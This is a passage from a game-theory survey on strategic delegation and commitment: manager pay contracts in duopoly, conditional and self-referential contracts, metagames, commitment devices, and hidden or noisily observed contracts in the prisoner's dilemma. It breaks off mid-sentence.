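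Profit is highest at *r* = 1, since the derivative of (1 + *r*)/(3 + *r*)² has the same sign as 1 − *r*. At *r* = 1, an owner who expands by one unit knows that her rival will too, so she bears the full effect of the expansion on the market, as if she were choosing the output of both firms. A smaller response from the rival makes expanding too tempting, while a larger one leads both firms to produce too little to maximize their profits.

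**Pay linear in revenue and cost.** In the contracts of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas, a manager who maximises a mix of profit and revenue in effect maximises revenue minus δ times cost, where the owner chooses δ. His best output is (*a* − δ*c* − *bq*₂)/2*b*, so he produces half a unit less for each extra unit from the rival. Changing δ moves his reply line up or down but does not change its slope. With *r* fixed at −0.5, the owners earn a profit of 0.08.

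*Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) casts some doubt on this prediction. In its experiment, owners in a duopoly could pay their managers based on profit alone or add a sales bonus. Theory predicted that owners would choose the bonus, but they rarely did. The paper considers this rational, because managers with different contracts did not play the subgame perfect equilibrium, so the bonus did not have its predicted effect.

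Suppose the manager's pay also includes γ times the rival's profit. Each extra unit the rival produces then changes the manager's best output by −(1 + γ)/2, which is the slope of his reply line. (Polo and Tedeschi print this slope as −(*b* + γ)/2*b*, which is the same only when *b* is 1.) The owner can therefore choose both the height and the slope of the line. Since any slope *r* above −1 makes the tangency point a maximum, the owners can support every equal pair of outputs at which both firms make a profit.

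The joint maximum requires *r* = 1 and therefore γ = −3, which is the pay rule from the end of the last section. In the market, cooperation raises the price for buyers, a problem covered in a later section.

Public contracts can support unequal profits. Suppose manager 2 always produces half as much as firm 1, and manager 1 always produces twice as much as firm 2. In the numerical example, owner 1 then earns *q*₁(30 − 1.5*q*₁), which is highest at 10 units, and owner 2 earns *q*₂(30 − 3*q*₂), which is highest at 5. The firms earn 150 and 75. Owner 2 would have earned 100 without delegation, so the restated 1991 theorem does not cover this outcome. Polo and Tedeschi's theorem does, because owner 2's individually rational payoff is only zero, since her rival could produce so much that she could not make a profit.

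### Reply lines that coincide

If straight reply lines support the joint maximum exactly, the managers face the coordination problem noted in the last section. Both lines have slope one and pass through the point where each firm produces 7.5, so the lines coincide and every equal pair of outputs is an equilibrium between the managers.

In the dilemma, we could avoid a similar problem by assuming that agents choose the equilibrium that is better for both of them. Here that assumption makes things worse, because both managers would rather shut down than produce 7.5. Under the pay rule from the last section, the amount each manager gets a share of is −450 when both firms produce 7.5 and 0 when neither produces anything.

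The same problem arises with unequal splits. At an efficient outcome where both firms produce, the owners' indifference curves touch without crossing, since otherwise both owners could gain by moving into the space between the curves. Each reply curve must touch one of these indifference curves, so the two reply curves also touch instead of crossing. In the 10 and 5 example, they again coincide.

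One remedy is to bend the reply curves so that they meet only at the desired point, as the modified pay rule in the last section does. Accepting slightly less than the joint maximum is simpler, and seems better than insisting on full efficiency. With *r* = 0.9, which requires γ = −2.8, the reply lines are straight and cross once, so the managers have a single equilibrium. Each firm produces about 7.69 and earns 112.43, only 0.07 less than the maximum. Each manager has a strict incentive to play his part, and neither owner can gain by changing her contract.

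However, it leaves little room for error. Suppose each manager, for some private reason, produces 0.1 less than his contract is designed to make him produce, whatever the rival does. Each then cuts output further in response to the other's cut, and both end up producing a full unit less. The closer *r* is to 1, the larger the effect of a small mistake.

### When effort is hidden

Polo and Tedeschi assume that a court can verify the agents' actions. They treat a contract on actions as shorthand for one on revenues, costs and rival profits. They acknowledge that this interpretation would be much less innocuous if some information were private. Merzoni's moral-hazard objection to the 1991 theorem concerns such a case, in which an owner cannot see how hard a manager works and has to motivate him through his results.

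Suppose both firms produce 7.5, and manager 1 could reduce his unit cost from 10 to 9 by working harder. His firm's profit would rise from 112.5 to 120. A target contract that pays nothing extra for profit above 112.5 gives him no reward for the cost reduction. If the owner extends the reward to 120, the manager can earn it without the extra work by raising output to about 8.7 at the rival's expense. A contract based only on the firm's profit cannot reward the cost reduction without also rewarding the increase in output.

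The rival's profit falls when manager 1 expands output but not when he cuts costs at the same output, so it distinguishes the two cases. This favors the relative-performance contract, but that contract also puts a very large weight on costs. With *r* = 0.9, the owner has to set δ at about 3.85, so a manager whose unit cost falls by 1 wants to produce 1.9 more units at any given rival output. If the rival's manager learns of the lower cost, he expands too, and the equilibrium price falls from about 24.6 to 5.4, below either firm's unit cost. Hidden effort can therefore disrupt even contracts with no flat part, though Katz's result for interdependent contracts covers this case.

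Some private information does less damage. In Merzoni's model, only the managers know *b*, which determines the size of the market. If *b* is half as large as expected, the joint maximum doubles to 225 per firm, and a target of 112.5 is far too low. But the same relative-performance contract works for any *b*, because a manager's chosen output and the output that maximises joint profit both vary in proportion to 1/*b*. To write it, the owners only need to know the unit cost and the price at which demand falls to zero.

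## How can two commitments depend on each other without going in a circle?

The contracts in the last two sections let the agent choose her action and pay her based on what both agents do. A conditional commitment can instead fix a player's action based on something about the other side. If both players make such commitments, each action may depend on the other.

Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. The shops can't both keep their promises, because each price would have to be $50 lower than the other.

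The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem. A player can have one of four rules for responding to the other player's action: always cooperate, always defect, match or mismatch. The table lists the outcomes consistent with each pair of rules, with C for cooperation, D for defection and Row's action first.

| | Column always cooperates | Column always defects | Column matches | Column mismatches |
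|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row always cooperates** | CC | CD | CC | CD |
| **Row always defects** | DC | DD | DD | DC |
| **Row matches** | CC | DD | CC or DD | none |
| **Row mismatches** | DC | CD | none | CD or DC |

Twelve of the sixteen pairs of rules determine a single outcome. The other four are the pairs in which both rules are conditional. In the dilemma, then, the rules fail to determine a single outcome whenever both players make their actions depend on each other's, not just when a promise is badly worded.

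An outside mediator could choose an outcome in these cases, but *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2009) points out that this would defeat the purpose of letting the players settle matters through their own contracts.

### Howard's hierarchy of reactions

Nigel Howard's book *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) avoids the circle by arranging rules in levels, which form what he called metagames. At the lowest level, players choose actions. Each higher level consists of rules for responding to the opponent's options one level down. In the dilemma there are 2 actions, 4 rules for responding to an action, 16 rules for responding to those 4 rules, and 65,536 rules at the next level.

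The first three levels are enough for cooperation. Suppose Row chooses one of the four rules in the table, and Column chooses one of the sixteen rules for responding to Row's rule. Row chooses to match. Column chooses the rule of cooperating if Row's rule is to match and defecting otherwise. Both players then cooperate and each get 3.

Row cannot gain by changing her rule. If she always defects, Column defects too and Row gets 1. If she always cooperates or mismatches, she cooperates while Column defects and gets 0. Column cannot gain either, since defecting against a matcher gives Column 1 instead of 3.

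There is no circle, because Column's rule is one level above Row's. But this does not explain how players who move at the same time could come to be on different levels. An appendix to *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) spells out the order of moves that the second-order metagame assumes. One player announces a binding reaction, the other player acts, and the first player then carries out the reaction. This is the sequential game in which a conditional promise already worked.

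Robinson (1975) argued in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma* that metagame theory does not solve the paradox that both players do better by acting irrationally. That seems correct for players who cannot arrange to move in turn. Those who can will need an enforcer, since Row would rather defect once Column has cooperated. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 version of the commitment folk theorem by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, also remarks that such hierarchies have not proven useful in applications.

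### Responding to the commitment instead of the action

Kalai and colleagues let a player delegate the choice of action to a commitment device, such as a lawyer or a published advertisement. A device can respond to the other player's device, but not to the action that device produces. Formally, each player has a list of devices, and a response function assigns one pair of actions to every pair of devices, so two devices that respond to each other still produce exactly one outcome.

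This is enough to fix the shops' advertisements. Suppose each advertisement contains a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price, both sell at $450. The promises are consistent because neither refers to the other shop's final selling price.

In the divorce example from the first section, each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, hire a tough one or appear in person. The full table below uses C for cooperative and A for aggressive, and lists Row's action first.

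| | Column hires a flexible lawyer | Column hires a tough lawyer | Column appears and cooperates | Column appears and is aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row hires a flexible lawyer** | C, C | A, A | A, C | A, A |
| **Row hires a tough lawyer** | A, A | A, A | A, C | A, A |
| **Row appears and cooperates** | C, A | C, A | C, C | C, A |
| **Row appears and is aggressive** | A, A | A, A | A, C | A, A |

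With the payoffs of the dilemma, a flexible lawyer gets Row 3, 1, 5 and 1 in the four columns, and a tough lawyer gets her 1, 1, 5 and 1. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and it is better if the other spouse does the same. Under the target contract, the slightest doubt about the other side made an agent defect, but here a spouse with doubts still does best to hire the flexible lawyer. Hiring two tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, but it requires each spouse to make a weakly dominated choice.

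The commitments are voluntary because a player can appear in person instead of using a device. Kalai and colleagues require that she can always choose her own action this way, and that the other side's device cannot respond to which action she chooses. The flexible lawyer is therefore aggressive towards any spouse who appears in person, whichever action that spouse chooses.

The second requirement matters most in games where players want to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, suppose Row declines to use a device, but Column's device can detect whether she is about to show heads or tails. Column then wins every time, and Row gets −1 instead of the average of 0 that she could otherwise secure by choosing at random.

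### A lottery that neither player controls

The lawyers are enough when a single cell of the original game gives both players what they want, but the fight-or-relinquish game of Kalai and colleagues has no such cell.

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can secure 2 by fighting, and no cell gives both of them more than that. In a repeated game they could take turns at winning the 10, for an average of 5 each. In a one-shot game they could try to achieve something similar by randomizing separately. If each fights with probability *p*, each expects

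2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 5/8, where it is 3.125. The rest of the possible gain is lost because both fight 39% of the time and both relinquish 14% of the time. To get 5 each, one player must relinquish exactly when the other fights, so a single random event has to govern both actions.

The 2010 theorem covers such lotteries. For any finite two-player game, there are two lists of voluntary devices, one for each player, that work for every lottery over the game's outcomes that gives both players at least their individually rational payoffs. For each such lottery, the game in which the players choose devices from these lists has a Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs.

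In the proof, a device has three parts:

1. a joint plan, which is a distribution over outcomes;
2. a number between 0 and 1;
3. a fallback action.

If both devices name the same plan, the fractional part of the sum of the two numbers selects an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ, each player takes her fallback action. A player can stay out by leaving the plan blank, which also leads to the fallback actions.

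Suppose the plan is that Row fights and Column relinquishes if the remainder is below one half, and they swap roles otherwise. If Row submits 0.7 and Column submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so Row gets the 10.

If Column picks his number at random, with every value equally likely, then every remainder is equally likely, whichever number Row picks. The same is true with the roles reversed. So neither player can bias the lottery, and they don't need anyone else to toss a coin. Row also doesn't gain by naming a different plan, because Column's fallback is to fight, which gives her at most 2.

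In the previous section's example of the trend setter and the copier, the copier must also pick his fallback style at random when he chooses a device. If the fallback were always style A, the trend setter could abandon the plan, choose style B and get 3. A random fallback holds the trend setter to an average of 2, but only if the trend setter's device cannot respond to the style the copier picked. Kalai and colleagues leave devices that could do so off the list. If such devices were allowed, a deviator would get 3, and the players could not sustain a plan that gave one of them 2.5 and the other 7.5.

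The exact theorem requires infinitely many devices except in a narrow class of games. However, for any chosen *n*, a finite list is enough for all plans whose probabilities are multiples of 1/*n*, such as a fair coin toss when *n* = 2.

The construction requires a common list of devices, a reliable way to tell which device the other player has chosen, and a way to keep the numbers secret until both players have committed. If Row saw Column's 0.6 first, she could submit 0.5 and be sure of winning.

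Kalai and colleagues suggest using sealed envelopes. In their example, two players contest an indivisible item. Each signs the same contract and encloses a 1 or a 2. If the numbers match, one player insists on the item and the other yields. If the numbers differ, they swap roles. Either player can make this a fair lottery by picking 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the other encloses.

The envelopes could even be public. Each player would publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else could feasibly tell which, but the player could later prove it by revealing the factors.

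Both players still have to name the same plan, and the theorem does not determine which of the many possible plans they will name. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs, which may not be natural in real life. They leave open whether an outside body would supply the list or the players would have to develop it themselves.

### Contracts that refer to themselves

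Peters and Szentes object that someone who draws up a list of devices can build the desired outcome into it. In their example, Pennsylvania exempts people from its tax if they work there but live in another state that has a reciprocal agreement. A modeler could get this outcome simply by adding a law called "reciprocal" to the list of possible laws and declaring that two states with this law exempt each other's residents.

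Peters and Szentes instead fix a formal language and allow any contract that it can express. They show that this language already contains the reciprocal contract. That contract seems to require an endless text, because State A exempts residents of any state that exempts residents of any state that exempts residents of any state, and so on. To be finite, the contract has to refer to itself.

Every finite text can be given its own whole number, called its Gödel code after the logician who introduced the method. A contract can then be a function that takes the code of the other player's contract and returns an action. For instance, Row could write that she will cooperate if the code of Column's contract is 5,000. But she needs the code of her own contract, and she cannot simply copy it in, because writing a number into a text changes the text and therefore its code.

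The solution is to use a template with a blank:

1. The template reads: "Find the text whose code is ___ and write that same number in its blank. Cooperate if the other player's contract is the resulting text. Otherwise, defect."
2. This template is itself a text, so it has a code. Call it *t*.
3. Writing *t* in the blank turns the template into a contract. Call it *K*.
4. To carry out *K*, find the text whose code is *t*, which is the template, and write *t* in its blank. The result is *K*. So *K* requires cooperation if the other contract is *K*, and defection otherwise.

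If both players sign *K*, both cooperate. If one signs *K* and the other signs a different contract, the other faces defection and gets at most 1. This isn't circular, because carrying out *K* only requires comparing two finished texts.

Players in different roles may need two different contracts that refer to each other. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible contracts in common agency problems*, gives an example in which two firms produce similar goods at no cost. A customer values one firm's good at 9 and the other's at 8.5, and is equally likely to prefer either firm's. Prices are whole numbers from 0 to 10. Without contracts that depend on each other, the firms' joint profit is at most 2.

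Each firm now offers a contract that sets its price based on the rival's contract. If the rival has offered the counterpart contract, the price is 9 for a customer who reports preferring the firm's good and 10 for anyone else. Otherwise, the price is 0. Szentes writes these contracts from two templates, each with blanks for the codes of both templates. Filling in the blanks gives two contracts that each identify the other exactly. When both firms offer these contracts, the customer buys the preferred good for 9.

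If either firm offers a different contract, its rival charges 0. Even a customer who prefers the deviating firm's good values it only 0.5 more than the rival's, so nobody buys it at a price of 1 and the firm earns nothing.

Peters and Szentes prove a folk theorem for any finite number of players who know one another's payoffs. A combination of definite actions can occur in a pure subgame perfect equilibrium of their contracting game if and only if it gives every player at least their individually rational payoff, calculated for definite actions. Each player's contract prescribes the planned action unless exactly one contract differs from the expected one. In that case, the other players' contracts prescribe actions that together hold the deviator to their individually rational payoff.

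The theorem also rules out payoffs below the minimum. A contract in this model can permit several actions, so any player can sign one that permits all of them and then choose a best reply to the others. In the fight-or-relinquish game, only mutual fighting meets the condition. To support the lottery that gives each player 5, Peters and Szentes adopt the construction of Kalai and colleagues. In the published version, *Definable and Contractible Contracts* (2012), Peters and Szentes show that if players have private information, contracts support fewer outcomes than a central designer could.

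This approach replaces the common list of devices with a common language. But each player's contract still requires the full text of the others, and a court still has to enforce the result. The judge doesn't need to know about Gödel codes, since the contract can include instructions for calculating them.

A less convenient feature is that *K* responds to the exact wording. A contract that prescribes the same actions as *K* but differs by a single symbol has a different code, so *K* requires defection against it. Peters and Szentes note that their language can also express a broader condition, under which a player cooperates if the other contract describes the same function, however it is worded. They see this as an advantage over computer programs, which cannot always recognize equivalent programs and may never finish running. (A later section covers cooperation between programs.)

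The advantage is smaller in practice than in theory. No procedure can decide the truth of every statement in arithmetic, so a contract in this language can have a definite meaning that no judge can work out. The contracts used in the proof avoid this problem because they only compare texts. Players who want a usable agreement would probably have to settle for similarly simple conditions or agree on the exact wording beforehand.

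### What happens when commitments disagree

One can also let commitments respond to actions and specify what happens if they conflict. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) accept a pair of such commitments if it has a consistent outcome that both players like at least as much as any other consistent outcome. Two players who each commit to matching the other's action in the prisoner's dilemma therefore cooperate. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent and both get zero.

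Two matchers are in equilibrium under this rule. A player who switches to always defecting gets 1, and one who switches to mismatching gets 0. For two-player games, Bastianello and Ismail prove that an outcome can occur in equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least the payoff she can guarantee herself.

This model relies heavily on the payoff of zero. In the dilemma, zero is less than the 1 that either player could get by defecting without any commitment, so someone would have to impose the loss. Bastianello and Ismail say that with four or more players, every combination of actions can be supported. The commitments can be arranged so that no player can create another consistent outcome alone, and anyone who deviates gets zero. The supported outcomes would include some that give a player less than she could guarantee herself in the original game, so the result seems to depend more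 on the penalty than on conditional commitment.

Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, assume a much weaker enforcer. Each player offers a contract containing a list of rules for everybody. If all the lists are identical, the rules bind. If any list differs, the contracts are void and all the players choose their actions freely. Celik and Peters compare this to a couple who are considering marriage. If they cannot agree on the terms, neither is committed to anything, and both have the same choices as before. (Their model also lets the offers reveal private information.)

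In the dilemma, voiding the contracts is as harsh as any enforced punishment, because two players with no contract both defect and get 1, the least that any punishment could give them. In the duopoly from the earlier sections, owners could enforce a harsher punishment than voiding the contracts. If the contracts are void, each firm produces 10 and earns 100, so neither owner will accept less. This rules out the unequal split in which the firms earn 150 and 75, but owners could support that split if they could bind themselves to flood the market after a deviation.

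The smaller set of outcomes may be an acceptable tradeoff. The enforcer only has to check that the documents match and then hold the parties to a plan they all signed. No firm has to carry out a ruinous price cut that it would regret.

### When the agent's effort is hidden

In all these models, a commitment directly fixes or restricts a player's action. A principal often cannot control an agent's action this way when the agent's effort is hidden. Katz's folk theorem for contracts that refer to each other, mentioned earlier, covers this case.

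Such references help in the dilemma. Suppose Row and Column each sign a contract that pays the agent 1 for cooperating if the other principal has signed the same contract, and 1 for defecting otherwise. The contract can refer to itself in the same way as *K* does.

If both principals sign this contract, each agent does best by cooperating, whatever she expects the other agent to do. If Row signs anything else, Column's agent defects and Row gets at most 1. The contract therefore gives the agents a strict incentive to cooperate and deters every deviation. As shown earlier, a contract that bases pay only on the two actions cannot do both.

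Suppose nobody can observe an agent's action directly, so the wage has to depend on a report that is correct 80% of the time. Under the first clause, an agent expects a wage of 0.8 if she cooperates and 0.2 if she defects. The 0.6 difference is far more than the 0.1 she would give up to avoid the effort of cooperating. The second clause works equally well, since defecting then earns her an expected 0.8 and takes no extra effort.

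The principal does not need to know exactly how much the agent dislikes the effort, as long as avoiding it is worth less than 0.6 to the agent. If the contract did not refer to the other contract, the principal would need to know the exact value, because only an agent who is indifferent when facing a cooperator deters every lopsided contract.

The advantage comes from using one clause to motivate the principal's own agent and another to deter the rival principal. In the duopoly, a single pay rule had to do both, which made it oversensitive to costs. With a separate clause for deviations, an owner can design the ordinary pay rule around her own manager's effort and output.

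Katz concludes that economists need to think carefully about which contracts they assume to be feasible. Whether interdependent contracts are feasible depends partly on who can see them. A court has to see both contracts to decide what either agent has earned, and each agent has to see both before she acts so that she knows which clause applies.

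## What is left of the commitment if the contract is hidden or misread?

The agents in the previous sections read the other side's contract correctly before they acted. A real contract may stay hidden, be visible only some of the time, or reach the other side with errors.

### Hidden contracts

Suppose Row and Column have both signed target contracts, but neither agent can see the other agent's contract. Row can secretly offer a contract that pays for defection instead. Column's agent cannot see the change, so she still cooperates, and Row gets 5 instead of 3. Column can do the same to Row, so neither agent has any reason to expect cooperation.

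Katz also found, for a wide range of games, that hidden contracts lead to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as no delegation. Column's agent cannot respond to a change in Row's contract, so Row treats that agent's action as fixed and pays her own agent to play the best reply to it. Column does the same, so in equilibrium the two actions are best replies to each other in the original game. Every equilibrium of the original game also remains, because each principal can give her agent a share of her own payoff, and the agent will then want what she wants. The dilemma's only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, so each principal gets 1 when contracts are hidden.

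Katz's conclusion requires common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do what the principal wants, and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. To see why preferences matter, suppose everyone knows that Row's agent hates exploiting a cooperator and would want more than 2 units of Row's payoff to do it. Row gains only 2 from the exploitation, so a secret bonus is not worth paying. Column's agent can then rely on the character of Row's agent without seeing the contract, as long as she can see whom Row has hired.

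A contract also counts as hidden if the parties show it to the other side and then secretly rewrite it. A later section covers that case.

### When hiring is itself a signal

Koçkesen and Ok point out two limits of Katz's result. His model doesn't cover cases where the other side can see whether a principal has hired an agent. It also compares only Nash equilibria, and when players move in turn, some Nash equilibria depend on threats that nobody would carry out. A hidden contract might make such a threat credible.

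Their bargaining game from the first section shows how. An accepted low offer gives players 1 and 2 payoffs of 5 and 1, an accepted high offer gives them 1 and 5, and rejection gives both nothing. This time, player 1 can see whether he faces an agent but not the terms of her contract. She may have the tough contract from the first section, which pays her for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, or a weak contract, which pays her for accepting either offer.

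An agent has the tough contract with probability *t*. Agents with either contract accept a high offer, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1. Only agents with the weak contract accept a low offer, so a low offer gives player 1 an average payoff of 5(1 − *t*). Player 1 does best with a high offer if *t* is at least 4/5.

This leads to two kinds of equilibrium:

- Player 2 hires nobody and accepts a low offer. Hiring would not help, because player 1 would think an agent fairly likely to have the weak contract, and would make low offers often enough that hiring does not pay.
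- Player 2 hires an agent and gives her the tough contract at least four times in five. Player 1 makes a high offer. Player 2 comes out ahead if hiring is cheap enough, just as he does with a public contract.

In the equilibrium with hiring, player 2 gains nothing by secretly switching to the weak contract, because player 1 makes a high offer anyway and the agent accepts it and earns the same wage under both contracts. In the dilemma, Row gains 2 from a secret switch. Hidden contracts can therefore support a threat that nobody has to carry out, but not a promise that the principal would rather break. This is still true if the players of the dilemma move in turn. If Column cooperates first, Row still gains 2 by having secretly paid her agent to defect.

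Koçkesen and Ok argue that the equilibrium with hiring is the more reasonable one. An agent with the weak contract does only what player 2 would do himself for free, so he has no reason to pay for her. When player 1 meets an agent, he should therefore conclude that she has the tough contract, even though he cannot see it.

Koçkesen and Ok formalize this idea as the well-supported equilibrium. A player who sees an unexpected move must interpret it as part of some equilibrium in which that move occurs, if there is one, rather than as a mistake. They study finite two-player games in which the players move in turn and see every move. Suppose such a game has a Nash equilibrium in which the principal gets more than in the subgame perfect outcome and the other player acts rationally at every point. They prove that the principal then hires an agent, and benefits from it, in every well-supported equilibrium,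 provided that hiring is cheap enough.

The result covers only games in which one side can hire. In the bargaining game, it also depends on player 2 being confident of a high offer. The tough and weak contracts do equally well if the offer is high, but the weak one does better if it is low, so a principal who sees any chance of a low offer would secretly choose the weak contract. The equilibrium with hiring therefore does not survive repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies. Koçkesen and Ok note that it does survive if there is even a small chance that player 1 sees the contract, because the tough contract then has an advantage.

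Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, likewise found that hidden delegation can benefit a player who could have played the game himself. The benefit depends on how likely the other side is to observe the delegation, whether the game can be repeated, and whether the delegate receives incentives or direct instructions. In an experiment, however, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that a responder who secretly delegated got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegate to accept low offers.

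### Contracts that sometimes come to light

Suppose each agent sees the other side's contract with probability *p*. An agent who doesn't see it assumes that the other principal has signed the expected cooperative contract, and cooperates. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) uses a similar set-up, in which a player who fails to observe an opponent's deviation must keep her original strategy.

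If Row pays her agent to defect, Column's agent finds out with probability *p* and defects, which gives Row 1. Otherwise Column's agent cooperates and Row gets 5. Row's average is *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*, whereas complying gives her 3. Complying is at least as good if

*p* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what Row gains by cheating unseen, and the denominator is the difference between Row's payoffs from cheating unseen and cheating in full view. The greater the temptation to cheat, the more often contracts must be seen. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 11 instead of 5, they would have to be seen at least 80% of the time.

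The threshold and the formula are the same as for the repeated game in the first section, although here a defector risks punishment in the only round rather than in later ones.

The threshold applies to agents who trust an unseen contract. Suppose that Row and Column instead use binding rules that cooperate only on sight, which means that each side cooperates if it has seen that the other has the same rule and defects if it has seen a different rule or nothing at all. A principal who uses any other rule always faces defection and gets at most 1. If the two sides' chances of seeing each other are independent, two principals who comply each get

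3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*².

This is more than 1 whenever *p* is above zero, so some cooperation is possible however rarely contracts come to light.

| Chance of seeing the other contract (*p*) | Defector facing an agent who trusts unseen contracts | Two principals whose agents trust unseen contracts | Two principals whose rules cooperate only on sight |
|---|---|---|---|
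| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Trusting unseen contracts is therefore better when *p* is at least one half, and cooperating only after seeing the other side's contract is the fallback when *p* is lower. The fallback also gives each principal a reason to make her contract easy to see. A later section discusses whether she can do so when her agent is an AI system.

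### Visible and hidden preferences under selection

A similar pattern appears in models without contracts, where selection takes the principal's place. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya study individuals who meet in pairs and act on their own preferences. Preferences that bring their holders higher material payoffs become more common. An individual's preferences correspond to the agent's wages, and the material payoffs to what the principal gets.

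Dekel and colleagues find that any stable outcome is efficient if individuals can see each other's preferences. If preferences are hidden, any stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and every strict Nash equilibrium is stable. In the dilemma, players therefore cooperate when preferences are visible and defect when they are hidden, as they do with contracts at *p* = 1 and *p* = 0.

When players don't randomize their actions, these conclusions mostly hold if preferences are almost always visible or almost never visible. The exception is that an inefficient strict equilibrium can become unstable as soon as there is any chance of seeing the other's preferences. For example, in a population of defectors, everyone gets 1. A few newcomers who cooperate only when they recognize their own kind also get 1 against defectors, but they average 1 + 3*p* − *p*² against each other, where *p* is each player's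 chance of seeing the other's preferences. The newcomers therefore do better overall, even if *p* is tiny.

Once cooperation is established, a rare defector among individuals who trust strangers averages 5 − 4*p*, while everyone else gets 3. The defector does worse than the others only if *p* is above one half. In that case the population is protected against simple defectors, though other kinds of newcomer might still do well.

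But Row and Column may not come from the same population. Buyers and sellers, for example, have different roles and different payoffs. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) finds that when each role has its own population, an inefficient outcome can be stable for any *p* below 1. This is because a move to a better outcome may benefit only one role, and the newcomers who would have to bring it about may then be unable to gain without also giving up some payoff. This particular obstacle does not arise in the dilemma, because both sides gain from moving to mutual cooperation.

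### Contracts seen through noise

So far, an agent could miss a defector's contract but could not mistake a cooperative contract for a defector's. If she saw a defector's contract, she could therefore be sure it was real, even if she had not expected one. Once she can also misread cooperative contracts, she has to decide whether to believe what she sees.

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this can destroy the value of commitment. In his example, a leader in a market chooses its output before a follower does. The payoffs below, with the leader's first, are the ones Turocy (2016) uses for this example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*.

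| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces a lot** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces the normal amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does best by producing the normal amount whatever the follower does, so both produce the normal amount and get 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader produces a lot, the follower responds by producing little, and the leader gets 5.

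Now suppose that the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will produce a lot, she treats a report of normal output as an error and still produces little. The leader can then switch to the normal amount and get 6, so producing a lot is not part of any equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. In the only such equilibrium, the leader produces the normal amount, and the follower ignores the report and does the same. The argument works for any error rate above zero.

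*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even when the follower can observe the leader's choice accurately, a small cost of doing so removes the value of commitment. A follower who is already sure of the leader's choice will not check it, and a leader who knows this has no reason to keep the commitment.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on excluding random choices. In Bagwell's example, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader produces the normal amount 1% of the time, which is the same as the error rate. It works as follows:

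1. A report of normal output is equally likely to be true or false, since a true one has probability 0.01 × 0.99 and a false one has probability 0.99 × 0.01.
2. After such a report, the follower expects 2.5 from either action, so she is willing to choose at random.
3. She produces little after 49% of these reports, and after every report of high output.
4. This makes the leader indifferent between the two outputs, so he is willing to randomize too.

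The leader averages 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. For an error rate of ε, his average is 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε). Turocy calculates that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the reports are at least 75% accurate. At 75%, the leader still gets 4.5.

Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the defence to more players. Except for special combinations of payoffs, a game with little noise has an equilibrium outcome close to a subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise.

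It is less clear that players would reach such an equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory of equilibrium selection that favours it. But in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) studied several processes by which populations might learn to play the game, and almost all could lead to the equilibrium without commitment. With finite populations larger than 1/ε and very rare random changes of strategy, players are in that equilibrium almost all the time. Only a process in which individuals continuously move towards their best replies always led to commitment, and Oechssler and Schlag consider its assumptions about information somewhat unrealistic. In the laboratory, however, Huck and Müller (1998) found that experienced players came close to the commitment outcome (*Perfect versus imperfect observability*).

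### Does a fixed rule escape the argument?

The same problem arises in the dilemma. Suppose each agent receives a report on the other side's contract. The report contains a warning 95% of the time if the contract pays for defection and 5% of the time if it is cooperative. Errors in the two reports are independent.

Suppose first that both agents have matching contracts and judge whether what they read is true. If Column's agent is certain that Row has signed the matching contract, she treats any warning to the contrary as false and cooperates. Row can then get 5 by secretly paying for defection, as in Bagwell's argument.

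A thoughtful agent heeds warnings only if deviations are common enough. If one principal in twenty pays for defection, true and false warnings are equally common. If the principals can choose only between the matching contract and paying for defection, there is an equilibrium similar to van Damme and Hurkens's, in which each principal pays for defection about 4.7% of the time. An agent with a matching contract responds to a warning by defecting about 54% of the time, and each principal averages about 2.86. Deviations might not have to be deliberate. Oechssler and Schlag cite a result by Adolph that commitment returns in Bagwell's game if players sometimes make mistakes carrying out their strategies.

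Target contracts do not work even with random choices. An agent with a target contract defects at the slightest doubt, and she has reason for doubt whenever the other agent might be acting on a false warning. If neither agent ever acts on a warning, both principals will pay for defection.

Now suppose that Row and Column each use a program with a fixed rule, which is to cooperate unless the report contains a warning. When two such rules meet, Row's payoff is:

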